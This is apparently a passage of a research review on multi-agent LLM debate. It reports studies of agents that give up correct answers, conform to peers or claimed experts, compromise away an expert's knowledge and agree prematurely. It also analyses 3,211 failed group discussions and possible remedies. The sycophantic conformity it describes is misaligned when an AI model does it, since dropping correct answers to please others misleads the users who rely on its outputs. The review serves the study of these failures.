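Running every saved copy of Olmo through the same conversations could help narrow down where the thanks come from. If they first appear after training on example conversations, Olmo probably learned them by imitation. If they appear or become more common only after the preference stage, the rewards are the more likely cause.

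## Debating agents that give up correct answers

The debates about zoos and school uniforms had no answer key, so researchers could not tell whether an agent was right to concede. With quiz questions, they can count how often an agent gives up a correct answer after reading a wrong one.

In *multi-agent debate*, several agents answer the same question separately. Each agent then reads the others' answers and reasoning and writes an updated answer. After a few rounds, the program takes a majority vote. Yilun Du and colleagues introduced this form of debate in 2023, hoping that agents would catch each other's mistakes, and reported better results on mathematical and factual questions.

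### What voting gains and switching loses

Voting helps even if the agents never talk. Suppose three agents answer a yes/no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time.

Now suppose that the agents see each other's answers and that, after any disagreement, each of them switches with probability 0.3, whoever is right.

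| First answers | How often this happens | Vote is right before switching | Vote is right after switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three right | 34.3% | always | always |
| Two right, one wrong | 44.1% | always | 61.6% |
| One right, two wrong | 18.9% | never | 38.4% |
| Three wrong | 2.7% | never | never |

In the second row, the vote stays right if both correct agents keep their answers (49%), or if just one of them does and the wrong agent switches (42% × 0.3, or 12.6%). Overall, the vote is now right 68.7% of the time, slightly less often than a single agent. Right and wrong agents are equally likely to switch, but the group starts with a right majority more often than a wrong one, so switching overturns more right majorities than wrong ones.

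A fair test of debate must therefore compare it with a vote on the agents' first answers, and not only with a single agent.

### Debates that made groups less accurate

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) made this comparison in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* with groups of three agents, combining GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in ten ways. The groups held two-round debates on 100 random questions from each of CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge), MMLU (exam questions from 57 fields) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The researchers repeated the experiment five times.

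Debate lowered a group's accuracy in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and test: all ten on CommonSenseQA, seven on MMLU and four on GSM8K. In the worst case, the accuracy of one Llama and two Mistral agents on MMLU fell from 40.0% to 28.0%, below the 34.0% that a single Mistral agent scored. The accuracy of groups of three GPT-4o-mini agents changed by no more than 0.8 points on any test. The standard errors range from about one to four points, so chance could explain many of the smaller changes.

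Some CommonSenseQA questions are open to reasonable disagreement. One asks what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, and the options include "wearing out", "falling apart" and "disintegrating". An agent could reasonably change its answer to that question.

When agents changed their answers, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to give up a correct answer when neither of the other two agents shared it.

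To test whether the agents were being sycophantic, Wynn and colleagues told them that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, and that they should maximise the total. The agents still gave up correct answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. A reward for accuracy should make an agent less likely to give way if it does so to please its peers, but not if it can't tell which answer is right. The result therefore fits uncertainty better than a wish to please, though a few lines in a prompt may be too weak to override a trained habit. The ordinary debate prompt may also have encouraged switching, since it described the other agents' reasoning as "additional advice" and asked for "an updated answer".

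### Agreeable and stubborn debaters

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, define sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of an agent's job in the debate. A debater's job is to defend an accurate answer, and a judge's is to assess the arguments independently. They measure the problem in three ways:

- The *disagreement collapse rate* covers debates that start with a disagreement and at least one right answer. It is the share of them that don't end with every agent agreeing on the right answer.
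- The *negative agreement rate* is how often an agent abandons a correct answer during a disagreement.
- The *sycophancy score*, from 0 to 100, is GPT-5-mini's rating of how far an agent echoed the others without reasoning for itself.

The collapse rate also counts debates in which the agents never agree, so agents that refuse to change their answers can raise it as easily as agents that readily give in.

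Yao and colleagues ran five-round debates between agents built on Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. In some debates the agents only compared answers, while in others a Qwen judge chose between them. The table shows accuracy in percent. For groups that mixed models, the single-agent column shows the better model's accuracy.

| Debaters | Test | Single agent | Debate | Debate with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
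| Two Qwen | MMLU Pro | 66.5 | 66.6 | 71.1 |
| Qwen and Llama | MMLU Pro | 66.5 | 65.8 | 72.3 |
| Two Qwen and one Llama | MMLU Pro | 66.5 | 73.0 | 74.2 |
| Two Qwen | CommonsenseQA | 85.5 | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| Qwen and Llama | CommonsenseQA | 85.5 | 81.0 | 86.5 |
| Two Qwen and one Llama | CommonsenseQA | 85.5 | 85.9 | 86.7 |

Pairs of agents without a judge did poorly, but three agents did much better on MMLU Pro. The pairs may have struggled partly because two agents who disagree can't produce a majority, and not only because of sycophancy.

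Yao and colleagues see sycophancy as a main cause of collapse. In the CommonsenseQA debates, the sycophancy score and the negative agreement rate correlated at 0.90. But GPT-5-mini's instructions define sycophancy partly as changing an answer to match the others, so an agent that switches often will tend to score high on both measures, no matter why it switches.

The researchers also varied the agents' agreeableness. They wrote eight system prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" who readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" who puts harmony above accuracy, and tried every combination. On CommonsenseQA, two Qwen agents scored between 82.0% and 83.9%, and did worst when both were peacemakers. They scored 83.6% without these prompts. Qwen and Llama together scored between 79.0% and 82.1%, and did best when both were troublemakers. Scores varied most for Qwen and Llama on MMLU Pro, with a range of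 5.9 points.

Yao and colleagues recommend mixing the two characters, since many of their best set-ups did so. The judge's character made little difference to accuracy.

Making the debaters very agreeable did some harm, but making them stubborn helped little. No pair in the CommonsenseQA experiment reached the 85.5% that one Qwen agent scored alone. Either prompting changes only how the agents talk, or agreeableness accounts for only a small part of the loss.

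### Taking the peers out of the debate

An agent in a debate gets a second chance at the question, a longer prompt and its peers' opinions all at once. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) separated the effects of these three changes. They ran teams of ten copies of one model for three rounds on arithmetic problems with large numbers (GSM-Hard) and difficult exam questions (MMLU-Hard).

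In the debate condition, each agent read the solutions of its nine peers before revising its answer. In one control, each agent read solutions to unrelated problems instead, and in the other, it saw only its own previous answer. All three conditions ended with a vote, and the table shows the vote's accuracy in percent.

| Model | Test | Peers' solutions | Unrelated solutions | Own answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
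| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM-Hard | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B | GSM-Hard | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM-Hard | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU-Hard | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | MMLU-Hard | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU-Hard | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Agents that saw only their own answers did better than the debaters every time, though the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens.

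The gap between the last two columns roughly measures the harm from a longer prompt, and the gap between the first two shows the added effect of relevant content. For Ministral on GSM-Hard, unrelated solutions lowered the score by 17 points and relevant ones lowered it by another 11, so most of the drop didn't depend on anything the peers said about the problem. For Qwen on the same test, unrelated solutions did no harm, and relevant ones lowered the score by about four points. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects, because a solution to another arithmetic problem may still contain a useful method.

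Bertalanič and Fortuna divide the failures into three types. In *sycophantic conformity*, agents adopt the majority's answer uncritically. In *contextual fragility*, the added text disrupts correct reasoning. In *consensus collapse*, the vote discards a correct answer that at least one agent has.

The evidence for conformity is weaker than it looks. Qwen's conformity rate on MMLU-Hard was 85.5%, but the measure seems to include agents that already held the majority's answer. When Qwen agents saw no peers, 81.7% of a team still agreed on one answer. In a separate test, the reasoning model Qwen3-8B had a conformity rate of 97.4% in the last round, although only 2.2% of its agents changed their answers. A more direct measure is how often agents gave up correct answers. On GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B did this 6.9% of the time with peers and 6.2% without them.

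Ministral shows the strongest case of fragility. Its agents gave up 70% of their correct answers on GSM-Hard after reading their peers' solutions.

Consensus collapse should also be compared with a baseline. For Ministral on GSM-Hard, at least one agent had the right answer 53.0% of the time, while the vote was right 20.7% of the time. Some gap is unavoidable. If ten agents guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 94% of the time, and the vote would usually be wrong. On MMLU-Hard, all three models had a larger gap without peers.

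Comparing individual problems gives more convincing evidence. Ministral teams solved 100 GSM-Hard problems when the agents worked without peers, but failed the same problems when the agents debated with peers. In 56 of those debates, most of the agents had started with the right answer.

### Preference training as the suspected cause

Researchers often trace this behaviour to preference training. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues studied sycophancy towards users. According to *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), they found it across free-form tasks and found that human preference judgements favoured it. A model trained on such judgements might also agree too readily with other agents.

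*Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) tested this by comparing chat-tuned models with their base models in four families of small models (Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen). Each model first had to give the right answer to a question with a probability above 80%. It then read scripted arguments for a wrong answer, supposedly from other models, rather than taking part in a live debate.

Base models gave up correct answers at least as often as chat-tuned models in 10 of 12 comparisons, so the weakness was present before preference training. In one case, chat training reduced Qwen's switching rate from 92.0% to 37.9%. Preference training may still add to the problem in some models.

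Where the peers' arguments appeared also affected how often the model gave up a correct answer. In the main experiment, chat-tuned Llama-3.1-8B faced three unanimous peers on 400 humanities questions. It gave up its correct answer 76% of the time when their arguments came in a user's message, and 98% of the time when the same arguments appeared as its own earlier messages. A habit of pleasing users would predict a higher rate for the user's message. When a user simply insisted on the wrong answer, the model gave way 44% of the time.

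Without names or a closing line about consensus, the peers' three arguments changed Llama's answer in 36% of cases. Adding a line saying that all three perspectives agreed raised this to 81%.

### When it is reasonable to give way

An agent that can't tell which answer is right may have good reason to follow the majority. In the example with three agents, an agent outvoted by the other two is right only 30% of the time, so it should switch if it can't judge their arguments. When every outvoted agent switches, each agent's accuracy rises from 70% to 78.4%, and the accuracy of the vote doesn't change. Yet in 18.9% of all debates, an agent gives up a correct answer.

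Counting such switches is therefore not enough to establish sycophancy. *BASIL* (2025) makes the same point about conversations with users, where an objection may contain real evidence, so changing the answer may be rational.

How sure an agent should be before keeping an answer its peers reject depends on how accurate they are and whether they make the same mistakes. If two peers are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, their agreement favours their answer by (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1. The agent should then keep its own answer only if it is more than 84% sure. If the peers are copies that always make the same mistakes, their two votes count as one, and the threshold falls to 70%. An agent that treats copies as independent will therefore give up its answer too easily.

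The agents' behaviour on hard questions seems to support this account. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that each of 12 models conformed most on the tasks it found hardest. The conformity rate was only 10.4% among six models that could solve at least 70% of the tasks alone. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) attributes some conformity to this kind of uncertainty and some to alignment training.

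However, a trained bias towards agreement would also make models conform more on hard questions if it multiplied the odds of agreeing, because that shifts an undecided model far more than a confident one. This pattern therefore doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

The votes are more informative because they show that Ministral's teams overturned correct majorities on GSM-Hard. This could not happen if agents switched only when a clear majority opposed them, so something other than deference to the majority was at work. Long prompts alone also hurt Ministral's performance, which makes fragility a better explanation in its case.

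### Hiding who said what

In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the content of an answer from the identity of the agent that gave it. Each agent debated with a copy of itself. The ordinary prompt showed which answer was the agent's own and which was its peer's, while the anonymous prompt gave both answers without attribution.

Let C be how often an agent takes its peer's answer after a disagreement, and O how often it keeps its own. In their model of debate,

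C − O = [(a₂ − a₁) + (w₂ − w₁)] / A

Here a₁ and a₂ measure the agent's prior belief in its own answer and its peer's, w₁ and w₂ are the extra weights it gives them because of their source, and A is the total. Two copies of the same model should give equally good answers on average, so the first difference cancels out over many questions. Any consistent preference for the peer must then come from the labels. Without labels, C and O should be about equal.

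Qwen2.5-32B came close to this prediction on questions from professional medicine. With labels, it took its peer's answer in 80% of disagreements and kept its own in 19%. Without labels, the figures were 51% and 49%. Across five models and four tests, labels moved agents towards their peers in 18 of 20 cases. Both exceptions involved Mistral-7B.

An agent that can't tell which answer is better has no reason to prefer its peer's 80% of the time. This is the clearest evidence for a bias towards other agents, although an agent that doesn't know it is talking to a copy of itself might reasonably assume that its peer is better informed. Such a bias wouldn't explain every case, because agents still took the peer's answer in 30 to 54% of disagreements when no labels showed whose answer was whose.

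### Removing the speaker

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, removed the other agent. They asked six small open-weight models a question, inserted some text, and asked again. The table shows how often the models gave up a correct answer.

| Inserted text | Correct answers dropped |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Six statements of an option that didn't exist | 15.2% |
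| Six statements of a wrong answer, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same, from numbered people | 57.4% |
| The same, from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Most of the switching happened even without a speaker, so politeness towards a partner can't be its main cause. Presenting an expert panel as the speaker increased switching by 13 points, while presenting numbered people as the speakers didn't increase it. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) similarly found that the claimed source of a belief can matter more than its content, with human experts having more influence than other models.

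Hu and Qu suggest that the models treat a stated answer as evidence, which would make their switching partly reasonable. But the models did not distinguish well between good and bad evidence. When the inserted answer was correct, the models fixed 63.1% of their wrong answers, so correct answers were about as persuasive as incorrect ones. In one test, two of the models dropped 52% of their correct answers even when the researchers described the inserted text as an unrelated random string.

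Many of the models also gave up answers they had rated as almost certain. The statements without a speaker changed 52 to 70% of the answers to which a model had assigned a probability above 99%. Deference would be hard to justify if those probabilities reflected real knowledge, but they may not have, because the models also assigned their new, wrong answers an average probability of 92%.

These experiments suggest a third explanation besides sycophancy and sensible deference. A small model may give too much weight to any answer in its prompt. Debate puts many answers in the prompt, so it would expose this weakness even in agents that are not sycophantic.

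### Teams that average away their expert

An agent would be right to follow another agent that it knew was an expert. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this. In one task, teams of four agents running on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini ranked 15 pieces of equipment by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. One agent in each team received the reasoning behind NASA's ranking.

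The team's ranking had 79% more error than the expert's own when nobody said who the expert was, and 82% more when the prompt named the expert. The agents evidently had trouble using the expert's knowledge even when they were told who the expert was.

In one discussion, the expert explained that a heating unit should stay low on the list because the crew would be on the sunlit side and their spacesuits already controlled their temperature. Another agent said that the expert had raised valid points, then proposed moving the unit up to "perhaps, 8th position" as a compromise. Teams that made more such compromises did worse, and teams that deferred to the expert did better. The error also grew with team size.

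These agents compromised with a teammate they knew was better informed, when it would have been more sensible to defer. They didn't drop their own views to follow a majority. Chat training may well encourage this kind of compromise, but Pappu and colleagues call that a hypothesis because they didn't compare their agents with base models. One benefit of compromising was that the team's result hardly suffered when the researchers told one agent to sabotage a ranking task.

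Teams of stronger models lost less accuracy. Pappu and colleagues gave five academic tests to teams built from models that included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They report a loss of 41.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. That loss is relative to the 47.5% of questions that at least one member answered correctly, while the team scored 28.0%. To reach 47.5%, the team would have had to know which member to believe on each question. The best single member scored 29.0%. The team came within two points of its best member on every test except MATH-500, a mathematics test, where the team scored 63.0% and its best member 73.5%.

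When the prompt named the most expert agent for each question, the MATH-500 score rose to 75.0%. The stronger teams could therefore make some use of expertise. However, the researchers used the answer key to identify the expert, which a developer can't normally do.

### Remedies and what they achieve

In Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiments, a single correct dissenter made Llama much less likely to give up a correct answer. When one of three scripted peers argued for the right answer instead of the wrong one, Llama gave up its correct answer in 5% of cases rather than 76%. When the arguments were presented as Llama's own earlier messages, the rate fell from 98% to 24.5%. Stating the right answer without arguing for it produced 80 to 90% of the full effect, so the quality of the dissenter's argument mattered little. This is a problem for developers because they don't know in advance which agent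 is right, and a dissenter with a wrong answer might be just as persuasive.

Warnings in the system prompt were less dependable. The best warning cut Llama's switching by 65 points under the kind of pressure it was written for, but by only 14 points when a user asserted the wrong answer and there were no peers.

Hiding the agents' identities is easy and doesn't require knowing the right answer. For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, it reduced switches from right to wrong by 64.3% and switches from wrong to right by 14.9%, so the agents kept most of their ability to correct mistakes.

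Adding a judge can also help. In Yao and colleagues' debates, it raised the accuracy of two Qwen agents on MMLU Pro from 66.6% to 71.1%. The judge also settled ties, so the improvement may not be due to reduced sycophancy.

Developers can also use a single agent instead of a debate. Bertalanič and Fortuna gave one Qwen2.5-7B agent a larger token budget and told it to check its work. It scored 66.7% on MMLU-Hard with about 600 tokens per question, while ten debating copies scored 60.7% with more than 17,000. Debate scored somewhat higher with their reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, which got 90.0% on MMLU-Hard after debating and 87.0% when its agents only revised their own answers, though the test had just 100 questions.

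Most remedies that make agents less likely to give up correct answers also make them harder to correct when they are wrong. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) reports this trade-off across 23 models. Reasoning made models both better at resisting wrong peers and more open to right ones on MMLU questions whose answers they could work out. The trade-off remained on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on SimpleQA, which tests isolated facts. Reasoning can expose a mistake in a calculation, but an agent that has never learned a fact has little to check its peers' claims against.

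## What went wrong in 3,211 failed group discussions

The debate experiments mostly tested one suspected cause of failure at a time. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) instead had groups of agents discuss ordinary test questions, kept the discussions that ended with a wrong answer, and classified what had gone wrong in each.

The Virginia Tech team ran 7,300 discussions on eight test sets covering finance, medicine, ethics, general knowledge, programming and questions that require combining several facts. Of these discussions, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those had lasted more than one round. The agents typically worked in groups of three, five or seven and ran on open-weight models, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-OSS-120B, none of which was a frontier model. The agents only debated, so the results may not apply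 to agents that work through shared files or long chains of tools.

In a standard debate, agents answered separately and then revised their answers in rounds, also stating their confidence. The revision prompt was more neutral than the one Wynn and colleagues used, since it asked agents to judge whether the others' reasoning was stronger than their own. The debate ended when all the agents agreed. If they still disagreed after five rounds, a moderator chose the answer.

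### Sorting the failures

GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, read each failed discussion, summarised the failure and wrote three to eight short tags with supporting evidence. The researchers had fixed six broad categories in advance, and the model sorted the tags into them. When many tags fitted no existing label, or one label grew too large, a clustering program grouped them and a second model proposed new labels. The procedure follows *TaxoAdapt* (Kargupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which sorts research papers by topic. Cemri and colleagues, by contrast, had people read traces before any categories existed.

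| Category | Example | Share of failed discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Agents keep a mistaken reading of the question after a correction | 94.9% |
| Consensus | Agents settle on an answer without checking it | 83.4% |
| Coordination | A moderator picks the wrong answer | 53.0% |
| Tools and evidence | Agents ignore a document they retrieved | 44.5% |
| Reasoning | An agent misreads the question | 43.3% |
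| Communication | An agent doesn't pass on what it knows | 14.2% |

A recovery failure occurs when a group fails to repair an error or to keep a better-supported answer. Such failures are almost inevitable in this sample because every discussion ended with a wrong answer after at least two rounds.

The most common specific labels were persistent wrong framing (the example in the first row), at 62.1%, and premature consensus (or premature agreement), at 59.6%. The second figure may be inflated because the model's prompt listed "premature consensus" first among ten examples of reusable labels.

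The model labeled only one discussion "sycophancy", but some of the 1,053 it labeled "social convergence without verification" may also have involved sycophancy, since that label covers agents who agree because others do.

Three people also annotated each of 200 failed discussions, first in their own words and then using the taxonomy. The taxonomy had a specific label for 93.4% of the errors they first described. The automatic labels, measured against the final human labels, had an F1 score of 0.91 for broad categories and 0.84 for specific ones.

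The first score is less impressive than it looks. A program that gave every discussion the five most common broad categories would score about 0.77, assuming people used the categories as often as the model did. The annotators also saw only failed discussions, so this check can't show how often the model would find the same faults in successful ones.

Model judges can find faults where there are none. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted errors in customer-support records and showed a judge model only the customer's request and the final reply. For four types of error that left the reply unchanged, the judge flagged 34 to 76% of the altered records, but it flagged the original, correct records just as often.

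### The same mistakes in successful discussions

Pitre and colleagues compared the failures with 500 discussions that lasted more than one round and ended with the right answer. At least one error appeared in 91.2% of them.

| Error | Successful discussions | Failed discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Tools and evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
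| Recovery | 37% | 94% |
| Premature agreement | 20% | 71% |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |

The researchers conclude that successful groups make mistakes too, but recover from them.

Consensus failures appear in 83.4% of all 3,211 failed discussions. The 93% given here comes from the same labels, but it leaves out the 934 programming failures, because the 500 successful discussions included no programming, and weights the remaining 2,277 to match the successes' mix of test sets. If the unweighted share of those 2,277 was also about 93%, only about 60% of the programming failures had a consensus failure.

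A more serious problem is that the researchers used different prompts to label successes and failures. For failures, they told GPT-5.4-nano that the group had failed and required it to explain why. For successes, they withheld the outcome and asked it to list errors it could support with quotations, if there were any. A labeller that has to explain a wrong answer is more likely to call the agreement behind it premature. The difference in prompts also affected small errors, since communication failures were more common in successes (34.6%) than in failures (18.4%). Pitre and colleagues therefore interpret only the large gaps.

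Another part of their study also casts doubt on one of the large gaps, the one in premature agreement. To train an early-warning model, they selected 152 questions that one group had answered correctly and another incorrectly. A different model, GPT-6 Luna, labelled all 304 discussions without being told which groups had answered correctly. It found premature agreement in 134 (44%), split almost evenly between discussions that led to correct and incorrect answers.

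Labelling noise can't easily explain why the gap almost disappeared. In two separate runs, the labels for premature agreement matched in 81.2% of discussions. Random errors large enough to cause that much disagreement would shrink a gap of 51 percentage points only to about 40. Question difficulty is a likelier explanation. Hard questions produce more wrong answers and more unsupported agreement, and comparing discussions of the same question removes that link. Hiding the outcome from the labeller probably matters as well. The definition of premature agreement was also slightly more explicit in this part of the study.

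Early agreement can be so common that it does little to predict the outcome. In *Stay Focused*, Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025) ran seven-turn debates, mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, and found that agents first agreed within two turns in 99% of cases. Eight human experts then read 170 debates in which the answers had got worse. Their most frequent complaints were a lack of progress (35%), poor feedback (26%) and a lack of clarity (25%).

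### One discussion, round by round

In this invented discussion, three agents must name the river that runs through the town where Johannes Kepler was born. The answer is the Würm, which runs through Weil der Stadt.

| Round | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Danube. Kepler is linked with Regensburg." | "Würm. He was born in Weil der Stadt." | "Neckar. He studied in Tübingen." |
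| 2 | "Danube." | "Würm. Regensburg is where he died." | "Danube. Agent A seems sure." |
| 3 | "Danube. Regensburg is the city people connect with him." | "Danube. I will go with the majority." | "Danube." |

In round 1, A and C each make their own mistake. In round 2, C adopts A's answer without checking it. In round 3, A and C ignore B's correction, and B drops the correction. The program then registers unanimous agreement and stops.

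Pitre and colleagues found the same order in their failed discussions. Reasoning and framing errors were most prominent in round 1, consensus errors rose in round 2, and failed recovery made up a growing share after that. The debate's rules produce part of this pattern. Agents can't follow each other in round 1 because they haven't seen each other's answers, and they can't ignore a correction until someone makes one.

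When all the agents independently gave the same answer in the first round, they were right about 82% of the time, compared with 46% for longer discussions. Easy questions probably account for much of the difference.

The agents' confidence became less informative as they talked. On a scale of 0 to 100, it rose from about 79 to 89 in discussions that ended with a wrong answer and from about 88 to 93 in those that ended with a right one. The gap shrank from nearly nine points to fewer than four.

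Agents in B's position usually lost. A correct minority persuaded a wrong majority in 5.8% of discussions, while in 13.5% the group overrode a correct minority and ended with the wrong answer. The minority prevailed less often in larger groups, winning about 41% of these cases in groups of three but only 12% in groups of seven. A correct answer can also get lost at the final selection. *M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) found that the component choosing the final answer could overlook valid reasoning from earlier in the debate.

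Even so, on five of the six non-programming test sets, groups corrected a wrong first majority more often than they abandoned a right one. The exception was ethics, where they abandoned a right majority in 12.3% of discussions and corrected a wrong one in 3.3%. These figures overstate the benefit of discussion if first rounds without a clear majority were counted as wrong.

The researchers also examined which errors tend to follow others. The last column of the table shows how often the later error occurred in comparable discussions without the earlier one, calculated from the ratios they report.

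| Earlier error | Later error | Rate after the earlier error | Rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature agreement | Ignored tool result | 11.6% | 4.2% |
| Premature agreement | Unchallenged weak evidence | 5.4% | 2.9% |
| Premature agreement | Ignored correction | 16.5% | 10.2% |
| Premature agreement | No recovery after an agent answers "unknown" | 25.5% | 18.9% |
| Ignored tool result | Premature agreement | 70.7% | 51.6% |
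| Ignored correction | Premature agreement | 60.4% | 49.5% |

Agents were more likely to neglect evidence after agreeing too early, but each error in the table followed premature agreement less than half the time. The reverse sequence was also common, and the rate of premature agreement was 19 percentage points higher after agents ignored a tool result. A hard question could cause both errors, so the order alone doesn't show that one causes the other. Premature agreement and persistent wrong framing often occurred in the same discussion, but neither was much more likely after the other.

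### What changed the outcome

The comparisons between designs are better evidence of cause because the researchers chose the designs. They paired groups that answered the same questions but differed in one feature.

Access to documents made the largest difference. It cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% across HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require combining facts from several texts. The average rate fell from 64.5% to 23.8% on HotpotQA and from 84.8% to 49.0% on MuSiQue. Agents without documents had to answer from memory, so documents would probably have helped a single agent a great deal too.

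Pitre and colleagues report that retrieval also reduced premature agreement. But they counted it only in failed discussions, so the count can fall simply because fewer discussions fail. Among the discussions that still failed, consensus errors were more common with tools than without. Better evidence clearly led groups to better answers. We don't know whether it made agents more careful about agreeing, because the count leaves out agents that hastily accept a correct answer.

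Increasing the group from three agents to seven, giving agents explicit roles, adding a supervisor or changing the model had no statistically significant effect on premature agreement, wrong framing or ignored corrections. These changes did affect other errors. Larger groups made fewer reasoning errors but suppressed correct minorities more often, and supervisors reduced switching back and forth between answers. On general-knowledge questions, Qwen-14B failed more often than a GPT model, mainly because its answers drifted.

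A rate described as "statistically unchanged" may still have changed. Correcting for 252 tests makes a moderate effect hard to detect, and the model comparison appears to rest on only a few hundred discussions. If a quarter of them had the label, two pairs of 100-question runs would give a standard error of about four percentage points, and a real change of eight points could easily go unnoticed.

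On HotpotQA, groups with explicit roles were right 67 to 76% of the time, compared with 32 to 39% for groups given only the question. But the groups with roles also had more information, because one role was an evidence reader that could see the documents. They did almost as well as groups in which every agent had the documents, which were right 74 to 78% of the time. Agents without documents must often have accepted the evidence reader's answer, so their willingness to agree was useful here.

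### Missing evidence or a habit of agreeing

The retrieval result suggests that groups fail because they lack evidence, while the other comparisons suggest that agents have a habit of agreeing that persists when the group changes. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested a situation in which both explanations can be true, because the group has all the evidence but no single agent does.

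In one task, four agents choose where to send people during an emergency. All four know that East Town has shelter and volunteers and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent has one private fact, for example that a dam is about to release water or that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town. Together, the private facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving the driveway to North Hill. In such discussions, weaker models often wrote something like "I agree, let's choose East Town" before the agents had shared their private facts.

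Across 15 models, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. On 18 of the tasks, the researchers made every agent disclose everything it knew in its first message. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents could use the evidence, but they hadn't shared it in the original discussions.

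Nobody had told the agents that their information differed, and an agent that assumes its colleagues know the same facts has little reason to list them. Telling GPT-4.1 agents about the difference raised accuracy on three tasks from 23.3% to 36.7%, and asking them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Human groups had a similar problem on these tasks, scoring 38.5% after discussion and 60.4% when everyone had all the facts, so the problem can arise without chat training.

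A small change in procedure worked much better than those requests. In each of two rounds, every agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the evidence and voted. On the 18 tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose to 80.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to 72.7%.

*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) supports the idea of a habit more directly. Ni and Zou asked models questions such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família is located. To answer "Madrid", the model must work out "Spain", which nobody mentions. Scripted peers then insisted on a wrong capital. In three of four open-weight models, agents that gave in still had a measurable trace of the original country in their activations, strong in Qwen3.5-4B and weaker in the other two. They had changed their answer without losing the knowledge behind it, although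 the trace doesn't prove that they still believed the original answer.

The design of the conversation mattered there too. When Ni and Zou hid Qwen3.5-4B's own earlier answer from it, the rate at which it gave in to its peers rose from 8% to 89%.

Groups may also converge without deference, because agents that share a model share its leanings. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) describes groups whose majority answer usually matched the one the same model gave when asked directly, even though the agents had started with different evidence and opinions. Changing the number of agents or their titles would not remove the model's leanings.

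### A warning one round early

Pitre and colleagues used the 304 matched discussions to train a model that predicts an error one round before it starts. The model uses 40 measurements of the agents' answers and confidence, rather than the text of their messages. The measurements include how evenly the group is split and how many agents have just changed their minds.

The model caught 69% of the cases of premature agreement, and 60% of its warnings were correct. It caught about 92 cases, missed 42 and raised 62 false alarms. A rule that gave a warning whenever the agents disagreed caught 97% of the cases, but only 45% of its warnings were correct. The model did best at predicting that a group wouldn't recover after an agent answered "unknown", with an accuracy of 89%, but that answer is itself an obvious warning sign. A rule that reacted only to the word would have caught more cases, with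 more false alarms.

The researchers suggest checking the evidence whenever the model predicts premature agreement, but they haven't tested whether this improves the final answers. In their matched discussions, premature agreement was about as common when the group was right as when it was wrong. Many checks would therefore interrupt a group heading for the correct answer, and a badly designed check could lead the group to abandon it.

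Labels may also be a poor guide to when to step in. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted software agents from different points in failed runs and measured their chance of success from each. Of the steps that model judges had labelled as the first mistake, 66% didn't lower the chance of success. Restarting from a point chosen using these measurements raised expected success from 44% to 57%, while restarting from the step a judge had labelled brought no improvement.
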